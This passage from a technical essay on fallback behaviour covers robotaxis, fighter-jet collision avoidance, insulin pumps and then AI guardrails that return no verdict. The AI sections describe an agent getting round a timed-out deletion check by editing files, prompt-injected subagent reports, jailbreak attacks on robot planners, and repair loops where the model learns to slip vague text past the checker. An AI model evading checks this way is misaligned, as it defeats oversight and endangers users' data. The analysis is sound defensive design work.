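A car with nobody on board needs a fallback that it can carry out alone. The industry calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry uses, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest available. Arizona's definition, which the NTSB quotes, requires only "a reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop.

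Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, had several ways of reaching this condition. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The analysis includes Cruise's scale of degraded states, which sets the car's response by how much driving ability remains. A car with a minor fault could finish its trip. A car with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that had completely lost its main driving functions stopped quickly in its lane.

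After a collision, the car had to avoid injuring anyone further and avoid causing a second crash by blocking traffic. These aims can conflict because a car has to move to clear the lane. The software based its response on an estimate of what the car had hit and on which side. As a sensible precaution, it treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a person. The correct response to a frontal impact like the one that followed was an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software chose the less drastic response of pulling over in the outermost lane.

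At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It traced the second movement to two mistaken inputs:

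- The software worked out the side of the impact from where its sensors had tracked the woman just before it. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could see only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact.
- The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

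If either input had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. In the first mistake, the software turned poor tracking data into a definite answer, like the guardrails that return "allow" when a check breaks down. A result of "impact side unknown" could have triggered the emergency stop instead.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already moving. A monitor for mechanical faults detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, put the car into a degraded state and stopped it 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software had briefly detected the woman's legs under the car but never classified or tracked them. Koopman notes that without the fault monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

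Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should know the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that a short wait for remote staff would have been justified. Waiting would have blocked a lane, and Cruise was already being heavily criticized because its stranded cars had held up traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved off so readily. Blocking a lane for a minute seems reasonable when there may be a person under the car, but doing so after every scraped mirror would disrupt traffic much more.

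California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023). According to NHTSA (2023), the federal road safety regulator, the defective software might wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said the recall covered cases in which the car should have stayed still. The company had installed the new software in its supervised test fleet.

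These facts come largely from documents that Cruise paid for. Exponent relied on the company's data, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. The accompanying legal review excluded the safety of the cars. Smith (2024) adds that the law firm's clients included GM, and that its review contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. The timings are probably reliable because they come from sensor logs, but the records contain much less about why Cruise considered it safe to pull over.

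### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or no longer know which way is up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, such crashes account for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014.

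Its purpose is to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, yet this comes last among its three main requirements. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives them in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without the system taking over.
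3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The F-16's collision-avoidance system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. According to Air Combat Command, if the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, puts it into a 5 G climb, and then returns control to the pilot.

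The ranking determines what happens when the data are doubtful. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* describes a system with the same three priorities. If that system cannot confirm that the danger is real, or that acting would make things safer, it does nothing.

As a simplified example, suppose an upright aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. It would lose roughly 200 metres of height while pulling up at 5 G, so the system doesn't need to intervene until the aircraft is a little more than 200 metres above the ground. If the terrain map could be wrong by 50 metres, the designers have to choose between an earlier pull-up, which would sometimes interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and a later one, which would sometimes fail to save the aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* says that preventing a nuisance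 warning has a higher priority than recovering the aircraft.

Doing nothing can make sense because pilots fly close to the ground far more often than they are about to hit it. A needless 5-G climb in close formation could cause a collision, and pilots who come to distrust the system may switch it off. Doing nothing also leaves a trained pilot in control, which is usually safe. It is not safe if the pilot is unconscious, which is partly what the system was built for.

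The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 has had no crash of the kind the system is meant to prevent in the more than eight years since it was installed. This presumably refers only to aircraft that had the system, because two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install it.

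The number of saves does not include the times when the system did nothing because of uncertainty. If one of those had led to a crash in an F-16 fitted with the system, the crash record should show it, so the absence of crashes is better evidence for the design than the number of saves. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, which implies that it will still miss a few.

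Uber's designers were also worried about false alarms. Auto GCAS waits while a crash is uncertain, then performs a strong, tested manoeuvre when one is imminent. Uber's software waited for one second, but when it still detected the danger, it responded weakly.

The Air Force has since extended the approach. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and researchers have developed a related system to prevent collisions between aircraft.

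### Hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin day and night. Too little insulin raises their blood glucose and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, while too much can lower their glucose enough to cause seizures or death. A hybrid closed-loop pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background dose automatically, but the user must still enter doses for meals. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* identifies Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, released in 2016, as the first commercial model. Clinical trials usually evaluate these pumps by how long they keep glucose between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre.

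An insulin pump has no safe state it can stay in indefinitely, as a car does when parked. Stopping the insulin is a good response to falling glucose, and the 670G can do this up to 30 minutes before glucose reaches a preset low level. But a pump that stayed off all night could make its user seriously ill. Repeating the last automatic dose is also risky, because the controller may have calculated it for a high glucose level that has since fallen.

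When the controller cannot rely on its readings, Medtronic's pumps switch to a temporary mode called Safe Basal, which delivers background insulin at a fixed, cautious rate without using the sensor. If the problem continues past a time limit, the pump leaves automatic mode and the patient manages the insulin by hand.

The time limit matters because a fixed rate gradually becomes wrong. Suppose a patient currently needs 0.5 units of insulin an hour, the pump delivers 0.8, and each extra unit lowers glucose by 2 millimoles per litre. Ignoring the delay before insulin acts, glucose falls by 0.6 an hour. A patient who starts at 7 reaches the lower limit of 3.9 after about five hours, but one who starts at 5 reaches it in less than two. In general, a degraded mode like this is safe for about as long as

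time available = distance from the limit / worst likely rate of drift

The pump may have no reliable measurement of how far the patient is from danger, because the sensor that provides it is the part suspected of failing. A designer therefore has to set the limit by assuming that the patient was already fairly close to danger.

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that adolescents and adults in a trial of a newer Medtronic system spent more than 94 percent of the time in automatic mode, with an average of 1.2 exits a week. Users switched the automation off themselves 0.3 times a week. Safe Basal timed out 0.3 times a week because nobody had calibrated the sensor, and 0.2 times because the sensor had expired. These timeouts made up about 40 percent of all exits.

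About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, roughly one every three weeks for each person, when a sleeping patient is poorly placed to take over. Still, the trial recorded no ketoacidosis, and its only case of severe low glucose occurred before the study phase began. One likely reason is that many patients have used manual control for years. The main harm from an exit is worse glucose control. Participants spent 82 more minutes a day in the target range with the automation than they had before.

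People in trials get more support than most patients, and everyday use can be quite different. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on a hybrid closed-loop system. Among those with analysed data, automatic mode was active 78 percent of the time after four weeks, 69 percent after three months and 63 percent after six. Six children stopped using it within six months, and four more stopped later.

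The children who stopped had begun with about the same long-term glucose control as those who continued, so poor initial control does not explain why they stopped. The work of using the system may be part of the reason. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, users of the 670G had to prick a finger and calibrate the sensor every 12 hours, and again whenever the pump prompted them. A child who missed a calibration could lose the automation. This would be another cautious mechanism that reduces protection because people get tired of it, but the usage figures alone can't establish that.

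Newer pumps do more automatically. Medtronic's 780G has an adjustable glucose target and gives correction doses as well as background insulin. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared the 780G with the 670G in adolescents and young adults. The 780G kept glucose in range for longer and produced fewer alerts, while the time spent too low was similar. In the trial that counted exits, missed calibrations caused about a quarter of them, so a sensor that needed no calibration could prevent many exits. That would help more than a better fallback because patients would need the fallback less often.

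### When a safe state is safe

All four fallbacks were safe only under certain conditions. Handing control to Uber's operator was safe if she was watching the road and had time to act. Pulling over was safe if nobody was under the Cruise car. Leaving an F-16 alone is safe if the pilot is conscious, and a fixed insulin rate is safe for a few hours if the patient's glucose is not already near a limit. Only the insulin pump's fallback had a built-in expiry time.

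It would therefore be better for a machine to check that a "safe state" is safe before entering it and, where possible, while remaining there. After a collision, for example, a robotaxi could stay still unless its sensors show that the space under and around it is clear. The car would then stay still if data were missing, whereas Cruise's software needed correct data to keep it still. Some conditions are impossible to check in time, and staying still is not always the least harmful choice, since a car stopped on a railway crossing should move.

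A second mechanism that doesn't share the first one's mistaken inputs can also limit the damage. The wheel monitor stopped the Cruise car even though the collision software had misjudged the impact. Volvo's emergency braking might also have limited the damage in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

These cases can't show which fallback is safest on average. The two crashes have detailed public records because they hurt people, and no comparable record exists of the times a robotaxi pulled over and avoided a second collision. Cruise's lawyers said the San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles driven by its cars. One event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. To find out whether pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane, an operator would have to record the outcomes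 of both in similar situations, including when nothing happened.

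## What do AI guardrails do when the check returns no verdict?

An AI guardrail usually has more time than a car's collision software. If a check on a coding agent's command takes five seconds longer than usual, the command runs five seconds late and probably nobody minds. But when a check ends without a verdict, the product still has to handle an action or a piece of text that no checker has judged.

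Four documented systems handle a missing verdict differently. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter for harmful text in Azure OpenAI, a service that companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own applications. Anthropic documents the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second AI model (the classifier) approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) presents a research system that screens what developers type into a coding agent, to keep passwords, personal data and company secrets from reaching the model.

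Products like these change often, so the table gives the month of each description.

| System | Trigger | Default | Signal | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (April 2026) | The filter is down or too slow | The answer goes through unfiltered | A success code (HTTP 200), with a `content_filter_error` object in the response | The application's developer decides |
| Codex auto-review (May 2026) | The reviewer times out | The action gets no approval | A timeout, reported separately from a denial | The agent continues, knowing that a timeout alone doesn't prove danger |
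| PolicyGuard (August 2026) | No answer within 10 seconds, a failed request or an unreadable answer | PolicyGuard blocks the prompt | BLOCK, as for a sensitive prompt | The developer can send the prompt again |
| Claude Code, actions (November 2026) | The check times out, or its result is missing or unreadable | Claude Code denies the action | A message that often names the cause | The agent may retry, but ten responses in a row without a verdict can stop its turn |
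| Claude Code, reports from helper agents (November 2026) | The classifier is unavailable | Claude Code delivers the report | A note to verify the work | The main agent checks the work before acting on it |

When a check returns no verdict, guardrails block actions and secrets by default but let text through. This roughly fits the harms involved, since a deleted database or a leaked password is usually far worse than a second attempt, while most unfiltered answers are harmless. The exceptions depend on who is reading the text.

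### When an unfiltered answer goes through

Azure's filter runs several classifiers on the user's prompt and the model's answer to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If it rejects the prompt, the application receives an HTTP 400 error. If it rejects the answer, the response lists "content_filter" as the reason the answer ended.

Microsoft says that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The application receives the standard HTTP success code, and the field that records why the answer ended has an ordinary value. The only sign of the failure is an error object inside another field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that checks only the success code and the first field will treat the unfiltered answer as if it had passed the filter, so Microsoft advises developers to check for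 the error object.

The filter fails open, but a developer can make the application fail closed with a few lines of code that hold any answer returned with the error. The application could then request another answer or run a second filter. Gemini CLI's policy check doesn't allow this, because it reports failures as approvals.

Microsoft cannot easily choose a default that suits every application, since it doesn't know what each one is for. A tool that summarises invoices can let unfiltered answers through, but a homework helper for twelve-year-olds probably shouldn't. Suppose the homework helper gives a million answers a day, the filter fails on one in 10,000, and one answer in 1,000 is harmful. About 100 answers a day then go out unfiltered. If failures are unrelated to content, about one harmful answer gets through every ten days. If the filter fails 20 times as often on harmful answers,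 about two get through each day. Holding back all 100 would make 100 children wait for a new answer, which seems a minor inconvenience.

The failure may also be permanent for one application. A user on Microsoft's public Tech Community forum had added a custom blocklist containing only a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting, which the standard filter missed. The blocklist stopped prompts containing the term, but the user reported that the filter's result was "always content_filter_error". One post can't establish the cause, but if the blocklist did break the filter, an attempt to make the application safer would have disabled part of its protection, and the success codes would have hidden this.

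Microsoft's overview doesn't give a failure rate, so developers have to count the errors themselves. Even a rough count would show whether a filter fails once in 10,000 answers or every time.

### When an action has to wait

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit most files in its project folder without review, but sends most shell commands and network requests to the classifier. A classifier outage therefore stops only part of the work. Anthropic suggests that the agent continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later, which limits the disruption from blocking.

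Either Anthropic's server or Claude Code can run the check. If the server doesn't review a session at all, for example because a company's network proxy drops the request for review, Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier. If the server does review the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action.

The agent's next step should depend on the cause, and Claude Code distinguishes several:

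- **The classifier is overloaded, rate-limited or slow.** The message names the cause where possible, and the agent can retry after a few seconds.
- **The classifier's answer is unreadable.** A retry usually works.
- **The conversation is too long for the classifier to read.** A retry fails until someone or something shortens the conversation. When Claude Code runs the check itself and a user is present, it asks the user to approve the action. With nobody to ask, the action doesn't run.
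- **A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request.** Something earlier in the conversation triggered that filter, so a retry will trigger it again. Claude Code tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should move on to other tasks.
- **The action changed after the review.** Users can install small programs, or hooks, that alter an action before it runs. The server's verdict then applies to the old version, so Claude Code can deny the new one until the server has reviewed it.

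The last case is easy to overlook because a verdict exists. Suppose the server approves a command that deletes one folder, and a hook then rewrites the folder's path. The approval does not cover the folder that the command would now delete. A guardrail should therefore count a verdict as missing if the action no longer matches the one the checker evaluated.

Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code gave the agent the same rejection whether the classifier judged an action dangerous or a separate filter refused the classifier's request. After a filter refusal, the agent might therefore have abandoned a harmless step or looked for a safer alternative to it.

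Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code denied every checked action after its login token expired, because every classifier request failed until something refreshed the token. Each denial was defensible, since no checker had approved the action, but together they stopped the agent for a reason unrelated to its work. Claude Code now refreshes the token and repeats the request once. This is better than letting the actions through unchecked, because the check was easy to repair.

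Some faults persist until a person fixes them. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, for example, if a customer's account lacks permission to use the classifier model, every retry fails until someone grants it.

#### Why ten failures in a row mean something

Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each action from a response without a verdict and let the agent carry on indefinitely. It now waits before some of these denials, so that the next attempt doesn't follow at once, and stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row with no verdict. (A denial caused by a hook doesn't count towards the ten, and Claude Code limits repeated explicit blocks separately.)

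A limit of this kind makes sense because ten failed checks in a row almost always indicate a persistent fault, such as an outage or a proxy that cuts responses short, and further retries are unlikely to help. If each check independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row would be one in 10²⁰. Even with a 50 percent chance, it would be only about one in 1,000. Three failures in a row would already be good evidence of a persistent fault, but a higher limit lets the agent keep running through a brief outage.

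A user who is present sees a warning and can send another message, which restarts the count. An unattended run ends with an error, which is inconvenient overnight but leaves the owner with a clear failure rather than a log full of denied commands.

#### What to tell the agent

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. The reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits. When the reviewer explicitly denies a request, OpenAI instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

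Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say whether the action runs, but it presumably doesn't, because actions need approval to leave the sandbox.

The wording can change what the agent does next. An agent that is denied permission to download a test dataset may give up on the download and test the program on invented data, but if it is told that the reviewer timed out, it can ask again and use the real data.

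But an agent could also respond to a timeout by finding a workaround that needs no review. If the check on a deletion command times out, the agent might empty the same files with its editing tool. Retrying the original action is reasonable, but a workaround should need a verdict too. Codex's sandbox limits the damage from such workarounds, but it can't protect files that the agent already has permission to change.

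PolicyGuard returns BLOCK both when the classifier times out and when it finds a password. Park and colleagues justify blocking by arguing that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. This is a good reason to block in both cases, but not to use the same label for them. A developer who sees only "BLOCK" can't tell whether to remove something from the prompt or send it again.

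Failing closed is less obviously right when the check limits spending. Some companies connect Claude Code through a gateway that enforces spending caps. If the gateway can't read its spending records, it blocks the request and reports "spend limit unavailable", which users can tell apart from "spend limit reached". For a cap of a few hundred dollars, as with Google's quotas, a few minutes of unchecked use would probably cost less than blocking everyone.

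#### Reports from helper agents

Claude Code can give part of a job to a subagent, a helper that works separately and reports back. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, checks the subagent's actions along the way, and reviews the finished work and final report before the main agent reads them.

If the classifier is unavailable for this last review, Claude Code delivers the report with a note to verify the work before acting on it. If the classifier finds something suspicious, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a security warning at the top. Claude Code therefore fails open for reports, although it fails closed for actions.

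This is sensible because a report changes nothing by itself, and withholding it could waste an hour of work. The lenient policy for reports is also much safer because any risky command that the main agent tries to run because of a report will still need a verdict. If the classifier is down for everything, Claude Code will deny that command.

The protection has gaps, though. If a subagent reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions, its report could pass them to the main agent. The main agent can edit project files without review, so a false statement such as "this security test is out of date" might lead to bad code. The note reduces this risk only if the main agent acts on it. Still, a note at the top of the report is hard to miss, whereas developers see Azure's error object only if they look for it.

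### How often checks fail, and how long to wait

PolicyGuard's classifier is supposed to reply in JSON, a standard format that programs can read, but in the main test 93 of its 927 replies were not valid JSON. PolicyGuard's design calls for blocking such replies. In the test, however, a program that tolerated formatting errors extracted the decisions from them.

This made a large difference. The classifier wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless prompts in the test. If harmless prompts accounted for their share of the 93 malformed replies, blocking all of these would have refused about 56 harmless prompts, or 10 percent. A forgiving program can avoid most of that, provided it accepts only a clear "allow" and blocks anything ambiguous. (STORM's check, which approves any reply that doesn't start with "No", is forgiving in the wrong direction.)

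Changing the model may be easier. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B gave malformed replies 15.5 percent of the time, while Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave none. But a readable verdict can still be wrong. Haiku caught 86.4 percent of the sensitive prompts, while PolicyGuard's main classifier caught 96.5 percent.

#### Setting the time limit

PolicyGuard's classifier took a median of 0.67 seconds to reply, and 95 percent of its replies arrived within 2.4 seconds. The default limit is 10 seconds, about 15 times the median. A limit of 2.4 seconds would have timed out about 5 percent of checks. If harmless prompts timed out at that rate, timeouts would block more of them than the 3 percent PolicyGuard blocks by mistake.

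A long time limit causes more delay during an outage, because every prompt waits the full 10 seconds before PolicyGuard blocks it. A developer who sends 60 prompts an hour would spend ten minutes of it waiting. A circuit breaker reduces this delay. After several failures in a row, the system stops calling the classifier for a while and blocks prompts immediately.

A guardrail can also stop a check after a short time limit and retry it. If 5 percent of checks exceed a 2.4-second limit and the delays are independent, both attempts fail only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05²), and the longest wait is 4.8 seconds. The gain is probably smaller in practice, since a check that was slow because of a very long prompt will be slow again.

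Small failure rates also add up over a long task. If an agent needs 50 checks and each has a 0.1 percent chance of returning no verdict, about 5 percent of tasks will have at least one missing verdict. If the chance is 1 percent, about 39 percent will. At that rate, an agent that stops for help at the first missing verdict would often interrupt long tasks, so it needs at least one automatic retry.

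A timeout on the action itself can also be misleading. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested agent frameworks and found that some let an action take effect after reporting a timeout. An agent should therefore check whether a payment went through before sending it again.

#### Slow checks on robots

Robots that plan with language models have less time to wait, and their guardrails differ greatly in speed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot. It used 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous instructions, and disguised the dangerous ones with five kinds of attack. The times below are averages for a whole safe task and exclude the robot's planning and movement. "Harm" is the share of dangerous instructions that the robot carried out to a harmful result.

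| Guardrail | How it decides | Seconds per task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, eight versions | One call to a fine-tuned classifier per check | 0.12–0.60 | 19.6–34.1% |
| RoboGuard | Rules that a language model adapts to the scene | 7.59 | 23.9% |
| MADRA | Debate among several AI agents | 9.72 | 13.4% |
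| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every movement | 22.81 | 5.8% |

The two slowest guardrails prevented the most harm, but slower guardrails weren't always better. RoboGuard took more than ten times as long as the classifiers and did worse than several of them. RoboSafe's low rate of harm came partly from intercepting almost everything, including 91 percent of the safe instructions.

These averages show that a designer can't give every guardrail the same time limit. If a task had ten movements, RoboSafe would add more than two seconds to each. A robot putting away plates can probably wait that long between movements, but a robot steadying someone who has stumbled cannot. The averages don't show how often a single check would miss a deadline.

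How much harm a missing verdict can do also depends on when the check runs. The text-only version of Llama Guard intercepted attacks after 2 to 6 percent of the normal task time when it checked the instruction, and after 30 to 88 percent when it checked the plan, because the robot had to finish planning first. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each movement, so the robot had already done part of the task when they intervened.

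As with moving a database, blocking is harmless only before the first step. If the robot is boiling water and the check on its seventh movement times out, the pan may already be on a lit stove, and stopping will leave it there.

It therefore makes sense to run slow, failure-prone checks before the robot starts and use fixed rules for each movement. Rules that compare text and states need no call to a remote server and add almost no delay, but they are weaker. AgentSpec still let more than a third of the dangerous instructions end in harm, so rules work better as a backup for when the slower check returns no verdict than as a replacement for it.

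### When text appears before the check ends

Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the first words while the model is still writing the rest. A guardrail's checker can judge a complete answer more easily than half a sentence, but users don't want to wait for the complete answer.

One solution is to hold back one small piece of text at a time and check it before displaying it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes this as the default for Azure OpenAI. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), Amazon Bedrock's guardrails also do this by default, which adds some delay. Users see the answer arrive in chunks rather than word by word.

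Both services also offer an asynchronous mode. In Azure's version, users see text immediately and the filter checks it afterward. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text.

In an example from Microsoft's guide, a user asks for song lyrics. When the filter detects protected text, it has fully checked only the first 65 characters of the conversation, but the application has already received text up to character 1,056. The application can remove those 991 characters from the screen, as Microsoft recommends, but the user may have already read or copied them. If another program is acting on the text as it arrives, removing it from the screen does not affect that program.

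OpenAI's interface, as documented in November 2026, can return moderation scores with an answer. When the application streams the answer, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. A user could read an entire 5,000-character answer before the application received scores indicating that the first line should have been withheld. OpenAI warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial answers may be more difficult to evaluate. A developer who must check text before displaying it can either wait for the scores or check each piece with a separate tool.

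A missing verdict is particularly hard to notice in asynchronous mode, where users see text before the filter has checked it. If the filter stops working, the text keeps appearing, just as it would if the filter had found nothing wrong. When the filter checks text before users see it, a failure interrupts the output and the system has to handle it.

Azure's stream contains the information needed to tell them apart. Each message from the filter gives the position up to which the text has been fully checked. An application could compare this with the amount of text received and pause the display when the gap grows well beyond 1,000 characters. The user would then see a delay instead of an unlimited amount of unchecked text. Developers would have to build this themselves, however, and many choose asynchronous mode to avoid delays.

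When asynchronous filtering was new, Microsoft (2023) restricted it to approved, trusted customers because harmful passages might appear before the filter flagged them. Now any customer with permission to change the filter settings can turn it on. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular toolkit, lists switching to asynchronous filtering among the fixes users have reported for slow, uneven streaming. A developer who makes the switch for that reason may not realise that the application now needs a way to remove text it has already displayed.

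## When should a repair loop stop trying and decline?

A checker that works as intended may reject every draft the model writes, leaving the system with nothing to send. The repair loop then has to try again or give up. Even though the checker examines each new draft, every bad draft is another chance for it to approve one by mistake, and some models stop improving after a round or two.

### One loop, step by step

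Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "Am I eligible for parental leave?", and company policy grants leave to full-time staff after 12 months. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes a loop that could handle the question like this:

1. The model drafts an answer: "Yes, you are eligible."
2. The checker translates the answer into logic and compares it with the policy. The answer is true for someone who has worked full-time for two years and false for someone who started last month, so the checker returns "satisfiable", its label for an answer that is correct only under some conditions.
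3. The application sends the draft back to the model with this finding and the relevant rules.
4. The model writes a new version: "Yes, if you work full-time and have been here for at least 12 months."
5. The checker examines the new version. If it passes, the application sends it. If not, the loop returns to step 3, up to a limit of typically two to five rounds.

When a repair loop reaches its limit, AWS recommends sending either the best response with a warning or a default message. Elsewhere on the same page, it advises blocking any answer that contradicts a rule and sending a fallback message instead. This stricter advice seems right for contradictions, because a warning is adequate when an answer omits a condition but doesn't correct an answer that is wrong.

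The loop can also prompt the user for missing information. If nobody has told the assistant how long the employee has worked there, rewriting the response won't produce a definite answer, but asking the user might.

Other tools offer more ways to handle a failed check. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, from the manual for its output-checking library, explains them using the example of a toxic-language filter applied to the model output "damn you!"

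| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask again | The library sends the model an error message and checks its new version |
| Fix | The library removes the offending word and returns "you!" |
| Fix, then ask again | The library checks the fixed text and asks the model again only if that fails |
| Filter | The library drops the failing field and keeps the rest, which here leaves nothing |
| Refuse | The library returns nothing |
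| Raise an error | The library reports an error, and the application decides what to do |
| Do nothing | The library returns "damn you!" and logs the failure |

Developers using the Guardrails AI library set how many times it may ask the model again. If the last version still fails, the library marks the result as not passed and leaves the validated output field empty, according to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.3.0*. The rejected text remains available in other fields. Guardrails AI's *Validation Outcome* lists a field for the model's raw output and warns that even the "validated" output may be invalid when the result is marked as not passed. The library therefore fails closed only if the application checks that mark before using any text.

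Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends that complicated applications raise an error instead of relying on fixes and repeated requests. The application can then respond differently to a toxic reply than to a missing date.

### Why more attempts can let more harm through

Suppose every draft is bad and the checker independently misses 7 percent of bad drafts. It rejects all of K drafts with probability 0.93 to the power K, so with a miss rate of β, at least one gets through with probability

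1 − (1 − β)ᴷ

The chance of at least one miss is 7 percent for one attempt, 20 percent for three and 52 percent for ten. To make ten attempts as safe as one, the developer would have to reduce the miss rate per attempt to about 0.7 percent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mainly theoretical paper about guardrails for AI agents, uses the same formula for a series of harmful actions.

Most loops receive a mixture of requests. Suppose a model gets 100, of which 80 are easy and 20 are beyond its ability. Each attempt at an easy request is good 90 percent of the time, and every attempt at a hard one is bad. The checker passes all good answers and 7 percent of bad ones. On average, the results are:

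| Attempt | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.0 | 2.0 | 3% |
| Second | 6.7 | 1.4 | 17% |
| Third | 0.6 | 1.2 | 66% |

The checker is just as accurate on the third attempt as on the first, but by then almost all the remaining requests are ones the model cannot answer. If the harm from a bad answer equals the benefit from a good one, the loop should stop after two attempts.

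*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that in code generation, when wrong programs that passed the tests were penalized, extra attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed a checker and found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. AI judges that rechecked the answers underestimated this effect.

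Retries may also help least with weaker models, where developers most want them because those models need more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems that a model's accuracy on a single attempt is strongly correlated with how often its wrong programs pass, with weaker models' wrong programs passing more often.

#### When the errors are related

The 52 percent figure assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. At the other extreme, the checker might miss every bad draft for 7 percent of requests and catch every one for the rest. Ten attempts would then be no more dangerous than one, because if the checker caught the fault in the first draft, it would also catch it in every later draft.

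Related errors also make it less useful to check one draft several times. If three independent checks must all approve a draft, a bad one passes with probability 0.07³, or about 1 in 3,000. If all three checks make the same mistakes, the probability is still 7 percent. A developer who assumes independence will overestimate both the danger of retries and the benefit of repeated checks.

Feedback can make retries more dangerous than the formula implies, because the model can learn from it what to change to get past the checker. After two rejections, the parental leave assistant might write, "Leave is there for people who need it, so go ahead and apply." This could mislead someone who started last month, but the checker may find no claim to translate into logic. AWS warns that a "valid" result covers only the claims the checker could translate. If it can translate nothing, AWS treats the answer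 as off-topic and suggests sending it without this check or relying on other guardrails.

The loop keeps any text that passes, including vague text, so vague text can get through even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The library's fix for "damn you!" has the same weakness, because the result, "You!", passes the filter but isn't a helpful reply. If feedback doubled the miss rate each round, from 7 to 14 to 28 percent, a bad draft would have a 42 percent chance of getting through in three attempts, compared with 20 percent if the miss rate stayed at 7.

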